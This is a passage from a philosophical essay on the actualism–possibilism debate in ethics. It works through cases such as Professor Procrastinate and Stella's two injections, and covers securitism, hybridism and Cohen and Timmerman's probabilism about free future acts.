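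Possibilists, including Patricia Greenspan, Fred Feldman and Michael Zimmerman, think Procrastinate ought to agree. They hold that an agent ought to perform an act if and only if she can perform it and it is part of the best act-set she can perform from then until the last moment she can act. The best act-set open to Procrastinate is to agree and write the review, so she ought to agree even though she wouldn't write it.

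Stella's case works in the same way. Actualists would say she should leave Bob alone, because starting would harm him. Possibilists would say she should give the first injection, because it is part of the set of acts that would cure him.

The two sides mostly discuss objective obligations, which depend on all the relevant facts, including ones the agent doesn't know. The same dispute arises over obligations that depend on her beliefs or evidence, and Zimmerman has a version of possibilism that uses expected values.

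### Castañeda's argument

The dispute began in 1968 with an argument about logic. Hector-Neri Castañeda claimed that utilitarianism contradicts itself, given the principle that "ought" distributes through conjunction. This principle, which most people would readily accept, says that if you ought to do both A and B, then you ought to do A and you ought to do B. Castañeda combined it with the utilitarian principle that you ought to do something if and only if it would bring about a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative open to you.

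Fred Westphal gives the example of a teacher, Tom, whose best option on a warm morning is to open the window and shut the door, since his pupils need both air and quiet. Distribution implies that Tom ought to open the window and that he ought to shut the door. The utilitarian principle then implies that opening the window has better results than any alternative, including shutting the door. But it also implies that shutting the door has better results than opening the window, and these can't both be true.

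This version is easy to answer. Lars Bergström pointed out that opening the window and shutting the door aren't alternatives, because Tom can do both. Westphal and Dag Prawitz proposed attaching times to acts, so that we compare each act only with other acts Tom could do at the same moment. They also suggested that an act is permissible if and only if it is part of a best act-set, a view later called possibilism.

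In 1972 Harold Zellner showed that specifying when each act takes place doesn't remove the contradiction. In his case, the best thing Tom can do is travel to campus and teach his classes. The next best is to lend his car to two people who want to go on a date. The worst is to travel to campus and skip his classes, which is what he would do if he went. Since travelling and teaching has the best results, Tom ought to do both, and by distribution he ought to travel to campus. But if he travelled he would skip his classes, so travelling has worse results than lending the car. By the utilitarian principle, it therefore isn't true that he ought to travel to campus.

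So we have to give up at least one of these assumptions. Possibilists keep distribution but stop judging a single act by its own results. They say travelling is right because it belongs to the best series of acts. Jackson and Pargetter judge each act by its own results and reject distribution, so they hold that Procrastinate ought to agree and write the review, yet ought not to agree. Goldman's 1976 version avoids the contradiction by denying that Tom ought to travel and teach, since travelling wouldn't lead to teaching.

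### When the best plan leads to the worst result

The main objection to possibilism is that an agent who does what it requires may bring about the worst possible result. This doesn't seem terrible when the cost is one student's job, but the stakes can be as high as we like. In the version where the first injection alone kills Bob, possibilists still have to say that Stella ought to give it, even if she would certainly omit the second.

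Greenspan and Zimmerman reply by distinguishing unconditional from conditional obligations. Stella is unconditionally obligated to give both injections, and therefore to give the first. But *given that* she would omit the second, she ought to leave Bob alone. On this account, the objection seems strong only because we confuse the two kinds of obligation.

Possibilists deny that Stella can infer an unconditional obligation not to start from the conditional obligation and the fact that she would omit the second injection. This is reasonable if the omission depends on what she decides now. Someone who plans to skip his classes can hardly use that plan to show that he has no duty to travel to campus. But if nothing Stella decides today would affect the omission, the conditional obligation is the only one she could sensibly act on. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature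 of Consequentialism*, grant that distinguishing conditional from unconditional obligations makes possibilism easier to accept, but think the distinction still fits badly with the consequentialist idea that people should act so as to bring about the best outcome.

Michael McKinsey extended the idea to a ranking of duties. Suppose Ben has three buttons. The first kills one person, the second kills two and the third kills three, and Ben presses the third. On McKinsey's view, Ben's primary duty was to press nothing, his secondary duty was to press the first button, and his tertiary duty was to press the second. He failed in all three. If he had pressed nothing, the lesser duties would not have existed. Likewise, Procrastinate's primary duty is to agree and write the review, and her secondary duty is to decline.

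### Advice and plane tickets

Suppose Procrastinate asks a friend whether to agree to write a review, and the friend knows that Procrastinate wouldn't write it. The friend should surely advise her to decline. It is then hard to believe that Procrastinate has a duty to agree.

Feldman and Erik Carlson answer that the best advice is sometimes false. The friend, too, ought to do the best she can, and if Procrastinate won't write the review whatever anyone tells her, the best the friend can do is get her to decline. Feldman compares Procrastinate with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, his parents shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though that is what he ought to do.

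The comparison doesn't seem close enough. The parents' trick works only if the child doesn't see through it, but Procrastinate's friend could explain all the reasons for the advice, and Procrastinate could accept them all and decline because of them. So the advice looks like a true answer to Procrastinate's question.

Sergio Tenenbaum replies instead that an adviser can treat Procrastinate's later conduct as settled in a way that Procrastinate can't while she is deliberating. Chappell (2015), in *Deliberative Openness and the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute*, agrees that Procrastinate can't treat the outcome of her *present* deliberation as settled, but thinks Tenenbaum is wrong to extend this to her future conduct. For Chappell, whether Procrastinate should treat an act as fixed depends on whether her present deliberation can affect it, not on whose act it is. She shouldn't treat a colleague's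 act as fixed if her deliberation now would affect it, but she should treat her own act next month as fixed if her deliberation now can't affect it.

Christopher Woodard objects to possibilism by comparing morality with prudence. Suppose Smith is afraid of flying, and nobody else has anything at stake in what he does. It would be best for him to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, and worst to buy the ticket and stay on the ground, which is what he would do if he bought it. Woodard finds it hard to believe that Smith should ignore the fact that he wouldn't board when he decides whether to buy the ticket. If that fact matters to what is prudent, we would need an explanation of why the same kind of fact doesn't matter to what is right.

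Zimmerman denies that he treats the two cases differently. Smith has as much control over buying the ticket and boarding when his absence would deeply disappoint a friend as when only his own interests are at stake, so he ought to buy the ticket in both cases. This is consistent, but it implies that a man ought, for his own good, to buy a ticket he will waste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers' intuitions about prudential cases are mixed. Some theorists of rational choice defend keeping to the best plan even when a later self would prefer to depart from it, but Smith wouldn't keep to his plan, so their view doesn't cover his case.

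### Excused by one's own faults

Actualism has the opposite problem, because it seems to excuse people from duties for being unreliable. On this view, a conscientious professor would have a duty to accept the student's request, but Procrastinate, who could write just as good a review, is excused only because she is disposed not to write it.

A more extreme example is a murderer who can easily kill nobody today and nobody tomorrow. If he killed nobody today, he would kill ten people tomorrow, but if he killed one person today, he would kill nobody tomorrow. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill one person today. They can defend this by pointing out that nine more people would otherwise die, but it is odd to offer the murderer himself this reason.

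An agent who has no duty to do something may still deserve blame for not doing it, which weakens the objection a little. Cohen and Timmerman acknowledge that actualism makes Procrastinate immune from criticism only when combined with a further assumption about how blame depends on duty, though they say that this assumption is widely accepted. Whether she may cite her own unreliability as a reason for declining is a separate question.

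Possibilists sometimes excuse people too, as Timmerman and Philip Swenson show with the case of Apathetic Andy. Andy can give his spare money to charity tomorrow, but he will do so only if he spends tonight reading Peter Singer, the philosopher who argues that we should give much more than we do. If he plays video games tonight, he will spend the money on more games. Reading and then donating would be exactly as good as playing and then donating, partly because Andy finds philosophy tedious. Playing is therefore part of one of the best courses of action open to him, so possibilists have to permit it, even though it will make him more selfish and cost the charity his donation. Actualists say he ought to read.

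Simple versions of actualism also impose duties that nobody could fulfil together. On these versions, Procrastinate ought to decline, because declining would have better results than agreeing. She also ought to agree and write the review, because doing both would have better results than declining. Goldman's 1976 version avoids this conflict by evaluating acts in order. We first identify the best act available at the first moment, then consider only acts that could follow it. Declining is Procrastinate's best first act, so she never acquires a duty to agree and write the review.

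Jackson and Pargetter keep both duties, arguing that each belongs to a different set of options. They point out that Procrastinate can still avoid breaking any duty. She has a duty to decline only because she wouldn't write the review after agreeing, so if she agreed and wrote it, she would have had no such duty. That may keep the theory from contradicting itself, but it is little help to a professor who knows she won't write the review and wants to know which duty to act on.

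Jackson and Pargetter's approach also depends heavily on how we divide up the options. Suppose a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, listed from best to worst, and that he would kill someone if he didn't gamble. Gambling is then better than not gambling, so on their approach he ought to gamble, even though he could go to work. They can add that he ought to go to work when we list all three options separately, but it is still strange that he has any duty to gamble.

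### What a decision today can secure

Actualism goes wrong even when the acts happen at the same time. Portmore (2013), in *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, describes a driver who is late for work and stuck behind a slow truck. If he accelerates and changes lanes, he keeps his job and his driving licence (worth 0). If he does only one, he crashes and loses his job and licence (worth -10). If he does neither, he loses only his job (worth -5). In his frustration he has decided to ram the truck, so if he accelerated, he wouldn't change lanes. Actualists must therefore say that he ought not to accelerate.

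This treats the driver's hands as a force of nature, like a hurricane whose path he can only predict. But he controls his hands as much as his foot, and if he decided to accelerate and change lanes, he would do both. Goldman had drawn this lesson from a similar case in 1978, and she revised her own view because of it. She considered two senses in which an agent may be able to do something later:

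- Stepwise ability: the agent can take the first step, after taking it she will be able to take the next, and so on until the later act.
- Ability to secure: if the agent wanted now to perform the later act, she would perform it when the time came.

Procrastinate has the stepwise ability to write the review, since she can agree to write it and, after agreeing, can do so. Whether she can secure it depends on details that the original story leaves out. Perhaps she would agree with no intention of writing the review, but would write it if she sincerely decided today to do so, in which case she can secure it. But if she would fail to write it even after a sincere decision today, then she can't.

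Securitists treat these two versions differently, because they take a later act as fixed only when no intention the agent could form now would change it. If sincerely deciding today to write the review would lead Procrastinate to write it, she ought to agree and write it, and her plan to break her promise doesn't excuse her. If no decision today would lead her to write it, she ought to decline. This answers the case of the driver who wants to ram the truck and much of the complaint about letting people off.

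Portmore's version includes attitudes as well as intentions, as long as they are permissible. For example, a man might be able to make sure at 2 p.m. that he eats a healthy dinner at 6 p.m., but only by convincing himself that his life depends on it. Portmore doesn't think the man has to adopt an irrational belief, so the man has no duty at 2 p.m. to eat the healthy dinner. The intention also doesn't have to describe everything that will follow from it. A new student may be able to secure a doctorate even though she can't yet intend to write about an idea she hasn't studied.

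Chappell defends much the same form of actualism, on which agents should consider every effective intention they can form now and choose the one that would lead to the best results. He thinks that any remaining disagreement with possibilists concerns bizarre cases, because people who really commit to something generally do it. When people are weak-willed, he says, they fail to form the commitment. He calls it "magical thinking" to treat the later choice as open if a commitment would make no difference.

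He seems right about what to do in such cases but too confident that they are rare. The summary of the debate on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, gives the example of Gifre, who would do best to eat one cookie and put the bag away. He can resolve to do that, but the first cookie would taste so good that he would change his mind, finish the bag and make himself sick. Gifre's case is not very bizarre. Marušić's would-be marathon runner presumably meant many of the exercise resolutions she broke. Gifre might be able to take one cookie out and give the bag to a friend, and securitists would then tell him to do that.

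### Objections about control

In *Actualism Has Control Issues*, Cohen and Timmerman (2016) explain more precisely what is wrong with simple actualism. Their example is Suzy, a sadistic doctor. Two shots of one drug would cure Sid completely, and two shots of another would cure him partially, so that he would live half as long. Otherwise he dies. As Suzy deliberates, it is true that she will give him no shots, that she would follow a first shot of the partial cure with a second, and that she would follow a first shot of the complete cure with nothing.

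Actualists conclude that Suzy ought to give Sid the partial cure, even though she isn't going to give a first shot. Yet they excuse her from the complete cure because she wouldn't give its second shot. Cohen and Timmerman stipulate that she has the same kind of control over both shots, and they can't see why one failing should reduce her duties when the other doesn't.

An actualist could answer that only the missing second shot affects the results of giving the first. Cohen and Timmerman agree that this is a real difference but deny that it is morally relevant. They seem to be right if Suzy could decide now to give both shots and would then do so, since the poor results of the first shot would be up to her. They recommend that actualists hold a later act fixed only if no intention the agent can form now would change it. On this revised view, Suzy ought to give the complete cure if she can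 secure it, and the partial cure if she can't.

Cohen and Timmerman disagree with Portmore about the agent's other attitudes, such as desires. In a variation on a case by Jacob Ross, General Ripper can press a button at 12:01 and again at 12:02. If he presses both times, nothing happens. If he presses neither time, an innocent man called Idris gets an electric shock. If he presses only once, Idris gets the shock and the world ends. Ripper dislikes Idris so much that he won't press at 12:02, whatever he intends at noon. If he had decent attitudes, he would press both times. Portmore's and Ross's versions of securitism therefore imply that he ought to press at 12:01, which would destroy the world. Cohen and Timmerman think he ought not to press, because people can't change their desires directly in the way they can make decisions.

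Portmore defends a theory he calls rationalist possibilism by arguing that agents have as much control, in the relevant sense, over the attitudes they form in response to reasons as over their voluntary acts. That may be a good reason to criticise Ripper for hating Idris, but it is a poor reason to tell him to press the button at 12:01 while he still hates him.

Securitism faces another difficulty, however we treat attitudes. Cohen and Timmerman imagine a woman who has promised to attend her former partner's wedding. Attending sober is worth +20 and attending drunk -20, while staying at home is worth +15 if she works on a paper and +5 if she plays video games. Suppose that nothing she decides this morning would keep her sober at the wedding or make her work at home. The best series of actions she can secure this morning is to stay at home and play video games, so securitism implies that she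 now has a duty to play them. But once she is at home, she can make sure that she works, so she then has a duty to work. Her morning duty is bound to disappear even if she does nothing wrong in the meantime.

Ross calls this the nonratifiability problem and designed his version of securitism to avoid it, but Cohen and Timmerman argue that his version doesn't succeed. They think the problem is serious because a fully rational woman who knew that the duty would disappear couldn't decide this morning to play video games, so securitism would give her a duty she can't fulfil.

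A securitist could say that her only duty this morning is to stay at home, and that playing video games is just what she is predicted to do. Cohen and Timmerman reject a similar suggestion because the value of staying at home would still depend on the games. It would, but that doesn't seem to be a problem, since people often count a predicted event in the value of an act without thinking that the event ought to happen. The difficulty is also less pressing for Stella, who has to decide only about the first injection today.

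### A moral duty and practical advice

Timmerman and Cohen's own solution is hybridism, which uses "ought" in two senses. In their *Actualism and possibilism*, Brandi's friend Ellen has invited her to a gig. The best outcome would be for Brandi to go and be supportive. She could do this, but if she went, Ellen's mediocre playing would irritate her and she would hurt Ellen badly. If nothing Brandi intends now would prevent this, hybridism implies that she *morally* ought to accept the invitation, as possibilism holds, but *practically* ought to decline it. The practical "ought" is determined by the best act-set she can secure now, and so following it minimizes her wrongdoing.

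The views give these verdicts on the two versions of Procrastinate:

| View | She could secure the review but would promise falsely | No decision today would lead to the review |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | Agree | Agree |
| Simple actualism | Decline | Decline |
| Securitism | Agree | Decline |
| Hybridism, moral obligation | Agree | Agree |
| Hybridism, practical "ought" | Agree | Decline |

Hybridism closely resembles the possibilists' pairing of unconditional and conditional obligations, except that Timmerman and Cohen say which "ought" should guide action. In these cases the practical "ought" agrees with securitism, and the two views differ mainly over how to judge the agent afterwards. If Stella can't secure the second injection and leaves Bob alone, securitists think she has done everything she ought to do, while hybridists think she has acted sensibly but still failed in her duty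 to cure him. People who believe Bob has a legitimate complaint will prefer hybridism, though they must then accept that someone can act wrongly by following the right practical advice.

### Saving two people and losing a leg

In *An Argument for Objective Possibilism* (2019), Peter Graham attacks actualism with a case in which the agent's later choice is generous. Chappell reports the argument and replies to it in *Actualism, Evaluation and Prerogatives* (2019). You can save two people without any sacrifice. If you do, you will then freely choose to save a third, and you will lose a leg doing so. According to Graham, actualists must treat this as a choice between losing a leg to save all three people and letting all three die. Morality doesn't require anyone to give up a leg in such a case, so actualists must permit you to let all three die. But that is absurd, because you could have saved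 two of them without losing anything.

Chappell offers actualists two replies. They could concede that sacrifices you would freely make later don't excuse you from taking the best option if you could avoid them in the possibilist's sense, while still counting those sacrifices in working out which option is best. Graham finds this a bit ad hoc. Or they could accept the conclusion, as Chappell is inclined to. He asks us to imagine someone who desperately wants to save the two people and then stop, but knows that no resolution she makes now will prevent her from going on to sacrifice her leg. Permitting her to do nothing no longer seems so terrible.

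In the comments, Graham asks about someone who feels no such distress, saves the two people and then cheerfully gives up a leg for the third. He doubts that it would have been all right for her to leave the two to drown. Chappell answers that an ordinary person of this kind could have resolved to save only two, so she did have to save them. Only someone who really couldn't keep such a resolution would be excused.

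Graham then supposes that the agent has a contract to save the two people as long as she can do so without losing anything as valuable as a leg. He suggests that if she let them drown, they would have a grievance and she would owe their families compensation. The example is forceful, but the wording of the contract raises the same dispute again. In one sense she can save the two without losing a leg, because she can save them and then stop. In another sense she can't, because no decision she makes now would lead to that outcome. Whether she has broken the contract depends on which sense of "can" we use.

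### The control that makes a series an option

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, actualists and possibilists can agree about everything Procrastinate is able to do. Both can accept that she has the stepwise ability to write the review and that she can't secure it today. They disagree about which ability makes agreeing to write the review and then writing it an option that morality should take into account.

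Possibilists think that stepwise ability is enough for a duty. Graham thinks that what happens through an agent's own later choices differs morally from what happens in any other way, because those choices will be as free as her present one. An illness that would stop Procrastinate from writing would remove her duty, but her laziness does not.

Goldman prefers the ability to secure on the grounds that an agent couldn't make practical use of a requirement to do something that no present wish of hers would bring about. The only part of the series Procrastinate can carry out today is agreeing, and that would leave the student with no job. Securitists therefore treat the part of her future that she can't secure as they would another person's conduct.

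Securitists have the better case when a first step must be justified by its results. The student and Bob would not benefit from the mere fact that Procrastinate could have written the review or that Stella could have given the second injection. But securitism also limits what Stella can justify by citing her record. The record shows how often she has finished treatments with whatever intentions she had at the time, but she needs to know whether she would finish this one after making the firmest decision she can today. If she has never seriously tried to finish, her record of thirty completed treatments out of forty may underestimate her chance of finishing this one. If she has always tried as hard as she could, a new decision gives her no reason to expect better.

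## What if there is no fact about what the agent would later choose?

Securitists tell Stella to ask whether she would give the second injection if she made the firmest decision she can today. This assumes the question has an answer, even if nobody knows it. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Timmerman and Cohen treat this assumption as a convenience that probably keeps the examples simple. They argue in *Probabilism* that it is false whenever the later act is free, and that giving it up changes what Stella ought to do.

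### Why a free choice might need an open future

Cohen and Timmerman begin with Helen Steward's idea that acting freely means settling a question that nothing has settled before. Suppose it is up to Stella whether she gives Bob the second injection tomorrow. On Steward's account, that question stays unsettled until tomorrow, when Stella settles it by what she does. This requires an open future, meaning that the past and the laws of nature leave more than one future physically possible. If determinism is true, the past and the laws settled the question before Stella was born.

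Classical logic poses a problem for this idea because it treats every statement as either true or false. If "Stella gives the injection tomorrow" is true or false today, the question seems to have an answer already. Cohen and Timmerman reply that this statement and "Stella does not give the injection tomorrow" are both false today. They avoid contradiction by interpreting each statement as a strong claim about the future. The first means either that there is a single actual future and it contains the injection, or that every physically possible future contains it. Neither is true if the future is open, and the second statement is false for the same reason. It is true today that it is *not the case* that she gives the injection, but this is a weaker claim than that she doesn't give it. Tomorrow one of the two statements will become true and stay true. Cohen and Timmerman therefore count a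 question as settled only when its answer can no longer change.

"There is a 30 per cent chance that Stella will finish" can be true today even if there is no fact yet about whether she will, because it follows from the present state of the world together with indeterministic laws. So an open future doesn't by itself leave her without a value for p.

This position requires Cohen and Timmerman to reject both determinism and eternalism, the view that past, present and future events all exist. If tomorrow's injection already exists at its own place in time, today's answer about whether it will happen can't change.

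### What could make the statement true?

Actualists say Stella should leave Bob alone because, if she gave the first injection, she would freely omit the second. Cohen and Timmerman ask what could make this claim, a counterfactual of freedom, true now.

Perhaps nothing makes it true that Stella would omit the second injection, and it is simply true. Molinists, who follow the sixteenth-century theologian Luis de Molina, accept truths of this kind and think they hold prior to the existence of the world. A common objection, which Cohen and Timmerman accept, is that a statement that could have been false needs something to make it true. Statements about the past can meet this demand even for someone who thinks that only the present exists. Caesar is no longer around to make it true that he crossed the Rubicon, but something did make it true at the time, whereas nothing has ever made it true that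 Stella would omit the second injection.

The alternative is that something makes the counterfactual of freedom true. Without eternalism, a future event can't do this, so Stella's circumstances and deterministic laws would have to do so together. Indeterministic laws wouldn't be enough, since they would leave it possible for her to finish. But if her circumstances and the laws guarantee that she omits the injection, she doesn't omit it *freely*, so the counterfactual is false in this case too.

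They have another argument, modelled on the consequence argument, a well-known case for thinking that determinism would leave nothing up to us. Applied to Stella's first choice, it goes roughly like this:

1. It is now true that Stella is in certain circumstances, and that if she were in them she would freely start Bob's treatment. Neither of these truths is up to her now.
2. It isn't up to her that, if both are true, she will start.
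3. So it isn't up to her whether she starts, which contradicts the claim that she starts freely.

The first step relies on the principle that nothing about the present is up to anyone at present. This is plausible for Bob's being ill or Stella's being undecided, but less so for the truth that she would start, because that truth is about what comes later. An opponent can say that it is true now only because of what she is going to do, and so is up to her. Cohen and Timmerman count every truth, including truths about the future, as part of the complete description of the present, but an opponent has no obvious reason to accept this. They offer the argument mainly to people who already accept the consequence argument, which seems the right audience.

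A compatibilist, who holds that free choice and determinism can both be true, would reject the argument's claim that a guaranteed omission isn't free. Suppose Stella would leave Bob half-treated because she doesn't care enough about him, and would have finished if she had cared more. Many compatibilists would count this omission as free. They could then say that her character and the laws of nature make it true that she would leave him half-treated, and they would reject Steward's account of freedom.

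An eternalist can say that tomorrow's omission exists and makes today's statement true. Cohen and Timmerman accept that if freedom were compatible with eternalism, at least some counterfactuals of freedom could be true. But eternalism gives actualists only part of what they need. On the standard theory of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if x were the case, y would be the case" is true when, of all the possible worlds where x holds, y holds in those most similar to ours. If Stella starts and then stops, our own world is the most similar one, and its future makes the counterfactual true. If she leaves Bob alone, the future contains no choice about a second injection, but this is when an actualist wants to say that she was right to leave him alone because she would have stopped. An eternalist who isn't also a determinist still has to find something that makes it true that she would have stopped.

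### Doubts about "would" in general

In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) raises a broader challenge that doesn't depend on any theory of free will. He points out that an act nobody performs has no consequences, so consequentialists who compare "the consequences" of several acts must mean the consequences those acts *would* have had. He thinks statements about these are hardly ever true.

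Suppose you help an old lady across the road instead of going to the pub. Hájek thinks it is false that the next coin toss would have landed heads if you had gone to the pub, since it might have landed tails, and false for the same reason that it would have landed tails. Stalnaker thinks both statements are indeterminate, so on either view neither is true. Which children people conceive depends on chance in much the same way, so there is also no truth about who would have lived later, how their lives would have gone, or how good the total result would have been.

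Determinism doesn't solve the problem with these statements, because "you go to the pub" covers many slightly different events. You might arrive 17 or 18 milliseconds after some second, and a deterministic world could develop very differently in each case. If we specify the exact millisecond, it becomes more plausible that a single history would follow, but you can't choose to arrive at that millisecond. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness and thinks it is worse than ignorance. Even if God told you which millisecond leads to the best future, you couldn't use the information. A perfect description of your arrival would also leave out everything going on elsewhere, which affects later history too.

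Even if determinism is true, there may be no fact about what Stella would later choose, which is a problem for compatibilists who hoped determinism would supply one. Suppose she will finish if Bob thanks her after the first injection and go home if he grumbles, and that tiny differences in how she gives the injection determine which he does. Each exact way of starting leads to a single result, but there is no fact about what she would do if she started in some unspecified way. The case of Professor Procrastinate is less vulnerable to this problem, because we can imagine her being so lazy that she fails to write the review however she agrees to it. The problem is most serious for agents who could easily act either way.

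The problem also arises in cases with much higher stakes than the ones about pubs. Suppose a psychopath is thinking of connecting a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. If he connected it, billions of people might die, but it isn't true that they would. A consequentialist who considers only what would happen can't adequately explain why he shouldn't connect it. She could answer that connecting it would expose billions of people to a *risk* of death, and that this is bad in itself. Hájek replies that their actual deaths would be much worse than the risk, and that her theory still gives those possible deaths no weight.

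Some philosophers accept that for any act you might have performed, one complete history would have followed, even if nobody could know which. They draw an analogy with predictions. Many people think that "this coin will land heads" can be true before the toss, because the world will take one particular branch of those ahead. (Anyone who thinks this about free acts must reject Cohen and Timmerman's account of the open future.) Hájek answers that a prediction about a coin is settled when the coin lands, but nothing similar happens for a coin that nobody tosses. So one can believe in settled truths about what Stella will do and still doubt that there are any about what she would have done.

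Hájek himself goes much further and thinks most counterfactuals are false. He even denies that the old lady would be happier for the next few minutes if you helped her, since she might have a heart attack. He admits that this goes against common sense. We don't have to go that far in Stella's case, because her record of completing thirty treatments out of forty implies a substantial chance of either result.

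Hájek proposes replacing claims about what would happen with chances. An act is right if it has the highest average value, with each possible result weighted by its chance given the act. These conditional chances are features of the actual world even if nobody performs the act, and they depend much less than results do on exactly how the act is done. A coin's chance of landing heads is one half however high you toss it. Often we need only know which of two averages is higher. If you drop balls through a board of pegs, you can be almost certain that moving the release point to the left will move the whole pile to the left, even though you can't predict where any one ball will end up.

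### Probabilism's conditions

Probabilism, the view Cohen and Timmerman propose, likewise relies on chances. It has four parts:

- There are no true statements about what someone will freely do, or about what someone would freely do in the future in given circumstances.
- Freedom requires an open future.
- Free acts can nevertheless have objective probabilities between 0 and 1.
- An agent ought to perform an act if and only if she can perform it, it is among the earliest basic free acts open to her, and it has a higher expected value than any other basic free act she could perform at that time.

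A basic act is one that a person doesn't perform by performing another act. Stella gives an injection by moving her hand, so giving it isn't basic. In Cohen and Timmerman's version, her first basic options are deciding to give the first injection and deciding to give none. The value in the last condition can be whatever matters for obligation according to a moral theory, so non-consequentialists can accept it too.

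The rule covers only Stella's next act, so she has no basic duty today to give both injections, though Cohen and Timmerman allow that a series of acts might be obligatory in a derivative sense. Whether she should take the next step also doesn't depend on how likely she is to take it. They suggest that this probability may affect how responsible she is, because starting was in a sense easier for her if she was 80 per cent likely to start than if she was 30 per cent likely to.

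Their list of options leaves out a distinction that mattered to securitists, between deciding to give the first injection and see how things go and firmly deciding to give both. Suppose that in the basic case Stella would have a 10 per cent chance of finishing after the casual decision and a 60 per cent chance after the firm one. The casual decision is then worth 20 × 0.1 - 10 = -8, and the firm one is worth 20 × 0.6 - 10 = +2. Under probabilism we can treat these as separate basic acts, and we probably should, because otherwise "start" has no single p.

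### The two lethal cases

Probabilism distinguishes between the two variants in which the first injection alone kills Bob, whereas actualists and possibilists each give the same answer in both. The break-even probability was about 0.999 if he would otherwise merely stay ill, and about 0.0001 if his illness would otherwise kill him tomorrow. Stella's p of 0.1 is far below the first figure and about a thousand times the second.

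| View | Bob would otherwise stay ill | Bob would otherwise die tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | Start | Start |
| Actualism, if she would omit the second injection | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Probabilism, with p at 0.1 | Do nothing | Start |

Cohen and Timmerman think most people will share probabilism's verdicts, and they are probably right. It seems reckless to risk killing a man who is only ill when she will most likely not finish, and foolish to let him die when trying to cure him has a one-in-ten chance of success and almost no downside.

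This comparison makes probabilism look slightly better than it should, however, because actualists are assessing a Stella who would definitely omit the second injection, while probabilists are assessing one who has a 10 per cent chance of giving it. If her chance were 0, starting would be worth -10,000 and doing nothing -9,999, so probabilists would also favour doing nothing when Bob is about to die. Cohen and Timmerman accept this result for versions in which Stella *can't* give the second injection once she has given the first. An actualist who said that starting would give Bob a 10 per cent chance of a cure, and then compared expected values, would reach the same verdicts as Cohen and Timmerman.

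Cohen and Timmerman can also explain why the original cases are so puzzling. On their view, these cases are impossible, because nobody can be free to finish and also certain not to. Readers who are told that Stella is perfectly able to give the second injection may still imagine that she has some chance of giving it, even if the example stipulates that she won't. That would explain why so many of them want her to start when Bob has almost nothing to lose.

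### Possibilism based on evidence

Possibilists can bring in probabilities too. Michael Zimmerman thinks that what people ought to do depends on their evidence. According to Smith's *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (2011), he contrasts this view with an objective one, on which people ought to do what is in fact best, and a subjective one, which appeals to what they believe. Zimmerman holds that an act is obligatory if and only if it maximizes what he calls prospective value. The agent's present evidence determines this value, according to Kiesewetter's *What kind of perspectivism?* (2018). The view has some surprising results. In an example from *Living with Uncertainty*, a review of Zimmerman's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Brenda can be justified in killing Alf in self-defence although he is no threat to her, so long as all her evidence indicates that he is a grave one.

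Zimmerman combines this with possibilism, so according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares the expected value of acts the agent *can* intentionally perform. He therefore treats evidence about Stella differently than probabilists do. If the drug may run out before the second injection, she may be unable to finish, which counts against starting. If she has plenty of the drug but tends to lose interest, her record is evidence about what she *will* do, and it counts only if it also casts doubt on what she can do.

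We can apply the break-even formula to Zimmerman's possibilism by replacing p with the probability that Stella will be able to finish. Suppose her evidence makes it practically certain that she can finish, but only 10 per cent likely that she will. The view then seems to require her to start in both lethal cases, just as the simple version does. If instead there is only a 10 per cent chance that the drug will last, she should do nothing when Bob would merely stay ill and start when he would otherwise die, as probabilism also says. The view therefore handles a shortage of the drug sensibly but ignores the danger that Stella's carelessness poses to Bob, so it only partly stops possibilism from recommending disasters.

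### Do free acts have chances?

Probabilism requires free acts to have objective probabilities, in addition to requiring an open future. Some libertarians, who believe that we have free will and that it requires determinism to be false, deny that free acts have such probabilities. Cohen and Timmerman name Lara Buchak and Leigh Vicens as examples, and cite Timothy O'Connor and Peter Furlong for the view that free acts do have them.

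Buchak's denial is a response to Peter van Inwagen's rollback argument. Suppose God repeatedly returned the universe to the moment before Stella chose whether to give Bob the injection, and let events run again. In some replays she gives it and in others she doesn't. If the proportion in which she gives it settled at about one in ten as the replays went on, she would seem to have had a 10 per cent chance of giving it, and her choice would seem to be a matter of luck. Buchak avoids this conclusion by denying that free acts have objective probabilities.

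If she is right, starting Bob's treatment has no objective expected value, and Cohen and Timmerman's last condition doesn't require Stella either to start or to refrain. It wouldn't even forbid the first injection if that injection alone would kill him and he would otherwise only stay ill. Hájek finds the same fault in consequentialists who have nothing to say about the doomsday device.

Hájek assumes that every statement that matters to consequentialists has a chance. He allows that someone might question whether free acts such as going to the pub have chances, but he thinks results can have chances *conditional* on a free act even if the act has none. For example, the chance that a coin lands heads given that you go to the pub is one half. This helps when the result depends on a coin or on how Bob's body responds to a drug, but it doesn't obviously help Stella, who needs the chance of one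 free act given another. If free acts have no chances, it is unclear why her second injection should have one conditional on her first.

Stella's evidence is a better basis for the probabilities. Hájek's other remedy for consequentialism replaces objective chances with credences, and he prefers credences that the evidence supports to those people happen to have. If any consistent credences would do, an overconfident Stella could justify starting just by being sure she would finish. Hájek admits that philosophers have made little progress in working out exactly which probabilities a body of evidence supports. Still, a record of thirty completed treatments out of forty clearly supports expecting her to finish more often than not.

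Past records help to predict free choices, which is why lenders check them. Someone who denies that free acts have chances has to explain this, because if there is no tendency behind Stella's choices, it is hard to see why thirty past successes should make another one likely. The most plausible explanation is that character and habit make some choices much more likely than others, even if they don't fix an exact probability. Stella's record might then entitle her to say that p is between 0.6 and 0.85. That is enough to decide both lethal cases, since the whole range is below 0.999 and above 0.0001, and the basic case, since it is above 0.5. A range of 0.3 to 0.8 would not decide the basic case, and she would then need some way of choosing without a definite probability.

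The metaphysics matters much less to Stella's decision if she relies on evidence. A compatibilist who thinks there is a hidden fact about what she would do, and a libertarian who thinks there isn't, can look at the same forty treatments and arrive at the same p. They would still disagree if Stella left Bob alone and his family asked whether she would have cured him. The compatibilist might say there is an answer that nobody knows, while Cohen and Timmerman would have to say there isn't one.

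### Does a low probability excuse her?

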